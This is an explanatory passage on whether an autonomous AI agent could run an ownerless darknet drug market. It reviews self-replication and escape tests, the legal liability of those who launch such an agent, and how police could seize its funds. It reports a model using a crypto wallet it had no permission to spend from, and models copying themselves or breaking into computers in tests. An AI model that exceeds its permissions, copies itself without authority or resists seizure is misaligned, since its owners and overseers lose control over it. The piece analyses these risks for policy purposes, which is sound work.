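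Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy running. A larger Qwen model gained full control of the second computer in 30 of 47 attempts, but in half of those it never started the assistant agent meant to do the copying. The smaller model copied its weights 27 times but got the copy working only 16 times. The larger model's success rate also fell along the chain, from 19% on the first computer to 9% on the next and 6% on the one after. With one try at each, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three.

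The test left out the hardest parts of a real escape. Each computer had a single deliberate flaw, no defenses, and suitable chips, and the agent knew where to find it. Few computers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would be the main obstacle. They also didn't test whether a copy could survive for months. Experts quoted by Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result mainly as a preview of better hacking tools rather than of AI escaping. An agent with a steady income might not need to break into computers, since it could rent servers, which RepliBench suggests models are better at.

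All the models in these tests are several releases old, so current ones would probably do better. Yet according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI no longer delays a release because of it.

To copy itself, an agent has to try as well as be able to. The UK institute found no model that copied itself spontaneously, but models may copy themselves when it helps with a task. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service with changing traffic, where they could create more copies of themselves to cope. Two small models never did. Llama 3.1 405B, a large one, copied itself in 80% of runs and went past three copies in 40%. An agent running a market could likewise copy itself on a busy day and leave behind copies that its owner didn't know about.

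By October 2026, AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, including in a widely reported attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes such episodes from a full escape, which it still classes as hypothetical.

### Would such an agent choose to run a market?

Qu and colleagues worry that an agent under pressure to earn money could turn to crime if crime paid better, even if its developer intended nothing illegal. They imagine an agent trafficking drugs and hiring people to deliver them. An agent running a market wouldn't have to hire anyone, since its vendors already handle the drugs.

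A market is a slow way to make money because it has to attract vendors and buyers, earn their trust, and stay at an address they can find. An agent that might lose its server next week would get more from a crime that pays immediately and doesn't depend on a reputation, such as fraud or theft.

An AI agent that needs funds may take them without permission, as happened in a minor incident at OpenAI. On June 26, 2026, an internal model needed tokens to test a cryptocurrency trading app it was updating. After failing to get free ones, it used a wallet it had no permission to spend from, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Although the model was trying to finish a task rather than to survive, it still took them because doing so was convenient.

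An agent whose only goal was to keep running would also need very little money. At $48 a day, a chip costs about $17,500 a year. The $1 million that Lin took from Incognito would cover that for 57 years, so an agent that had made that much would have no financial reason to continue the market.

An ownerless market therefore seems more likely to begin with a person than with a runaway agent. Someone might tell an agent to run a market forever, as a political gesture or an experiment, and then walk away. An owner might also die or lose the keys. But most people who set up a market would presumably want to make money from it. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developers or pass on part of their income. A market run that way would still have a human owner, and police could follow the payments.

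### OpenBazaar had no operator and few users

Programmers tried to build online markets without an operator long before AI agents could replace one. A few months after the FBI closed Silk Road, a group at a 2014 programming contest in Toronto built a prototype marketplace with no central site to seize. Another team took it over, renamed it OpenBazaar and directed it toward lawful trade. The first version appeared in April 2016. Each user ran a program that connected directly to other users, and nobody collected a commission.

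Users also chose who would settle their disputes, a choice the operator makes on an ordinary market. Each seller listed acceptable moderators, and the buyer picked one when placing an order. Multi-signature payment kept the moderator from taking the money alone. Co-founder Brian Hoffman told Bitcoin Magazine that the buyer, seller and moderator all needed to be able to talk openly with one another. Buyers had to work out for themselves whether a moderator was honest or a friend of the seller.

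Few people used the network. In *Open Market or Ghost Town*, Arps and Christin monitored it for about 14 months from June 2018 and found 6,651 participants. More than half were seen on at most one day, and only about 80 were active on an average day. Archetyp, by comparison, had more than 600,000 users. BeInCrypto attributes the low use to inconvenience, because buyers had to install a program and a new seller's shop disappeared whenever the seller's computer was off. With fewer buyers, sellers had less reason to stay.

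The project also depended on a company, OB1, which developed the software and ran the default search engine. CoinDesk reports that OB1 had raised $9.25 million from investors, but by September 2020 it had nearly run out of money and was relying on donations. OB1 shut down most of its servers in January 2021. The project announced a comeback on November 24, 2026.

OpenBazaar's failure suggests that people want someone to keep a market convenient and vouch for the people on it. It is weaker evidence about drug buyers, because OB1's search engine filtered out narcotics. Users of darknet markets also do a lot of business without the operator. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021) compares the Bitcoin that users sent to and received from 40 markets with what the same users sent directly to one another:

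| Market | Between users and the market | Directly between users |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay | $1,106 million | $1,581 million |
| Agora | $274 million | $558 million |
| Abraxas | $49 million | $62 million |

Some of the direct payments may have had nothing to do with drugs, but the totals suggest that many people use a market to find trading partners and then deal with them privately. They may need a central market more for introductions than for holding their money. An agent could run one without an owner. OpenBazaar never tried that, so its history doesn't show that an ownerless market run by an agent would fail.

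### Who is liable?

No court can jail an agent, and Qu and colleagues note that software can't be held legally responsible. Courts look for a person or company instead. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

The person who launched the market is the easiest to blame. US law punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so using an agent is no defense for someone who told it to sell drugs, even if they later walked away. The case against them is much weaker if they launched a lawful shop and the agent later began selling drugs, because serious drug crimes generally require knowledge or intent. The agent's own intentions don't substitute for the person's. In a 2024 essay, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that the law should treat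 AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of care.

| Possible defendant | When the case is strongest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever launched it | They meant it to run an illicit market | Finding them, or proving intent |
| Whoever profits | They know where the money comes from | The agent may keep everything |
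| The host | It keeps serving the site after learning what it is | Encryption hides the site's contents |
| The model's developer | It knowingly helped this particular market | The model has countless lawful uses |

The closest precedents come from Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. It consists of small programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main ones, which have run ever since without an operator. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block the unchangeable programs, because nobody could own or control them and they were therefore not "property". The Treasury lifted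 the sanctions in March 2025.

Courts have convicted two of the developers of Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court found Alexey Pertsev guilty of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court held him responsible because the software worked as he and his colleagues had designed it, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

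An ownerless drug market would be in a weaker legal position than the Tornado Cash programs. The appeals court's reasoning depended on code that nobody could alter, so it probably wouldn't protect the market's rented server, which belongs to somebody, its wallet, or rules that the market can change itself. A designer who built a site specifically to sell drugs also couldn't claim, as Storm did, to have written a privacy tool that criminals happened to use.

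Some courts have also found ways to sue an organization with no obvious owner. In 2023 a federal judge in California ruled that Ooki DAO, a trading service governed by its token holders' votes, could be sued as an association, fined it about $644,000 and ordered its website shut down. In a 2024 case involving Lido, a similar organization, a judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that large investors who helped govern it were its partners and could share its debts. People who held voting tokens in an agent-run market might face similar claims, but these rulings don't help if the agent has no members.

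*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that responsibility for an independent agent would be spread across model providers, chip makers, hosts and token holders, none of whom could see inside it or stop it. The paper may be right about responsibility, since each party would have done only a small and mostly lawful part. But a host could still shut down the computer the agent runs on, even without being able to see inside it.

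All of these cases also need a defendant investigators can identify. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the cryptocurrency-mixing service Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to it reliable enough. If whoever launched an agent-run market left no such evidence, prosecutors might never get to argue about intent.

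### What police can do without a defendant

The US government can sue property instead of a person, a procedure called civil forfeiture. In November 2020 it sued 69,370 bitcoins, then worth about $1 billion, which a hacker had stolen from Silk Road years earlier. Court papers identified the hacker only as "Individual X". The government could sue an ownerless agent's wallet in the same way.

Winning the case would not by itself get police the money, however. Individual X agreed to hand over the bitcoins, but an agent might refuse. Police would then need the keys, which they might find on a seized server, or help from a company that can freeze the currency. Some agents keep their keys sealed inside a special chip, where even the person who launched the agent can't read them. Police could turn off the computer, but they still couldn't take the money. Unless a copy of the keys existed elsewhere,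 the agent would also lose access to the money, and any users with deposits there would lose them.

Freezing part of the money could still be enough to stop the agent. With $5,000 in reserve and costs of $48 a day, an agent could last about 104 days without income, or 26 to 42 days if it needed the more expensive chips. A human owner could pay the bills from savings until business recovered, but an ownerless agent would have to find new income before the reserve ran out.

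Qu and colleagues propose using an agent's assets to pay for the harm it does, for example by requiring insurance or a bond, while keeping the people who enable or profit from it liable. They also warn that treating agents as legal persons could let their creators shift blame onto them. Nobody launching a drug market would buy the insurance, but the rule could give hosts a reason to ask who is responsible for an agent before renting it a server.

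Air and colleagues point out that stopping a self-copying agent means disabling every copy. Stopping a market is easier for police, because its users would leave if the site kept disappearing or lost their deposits, even if a copy of the agent survived. That copy could still turn to other crimes.
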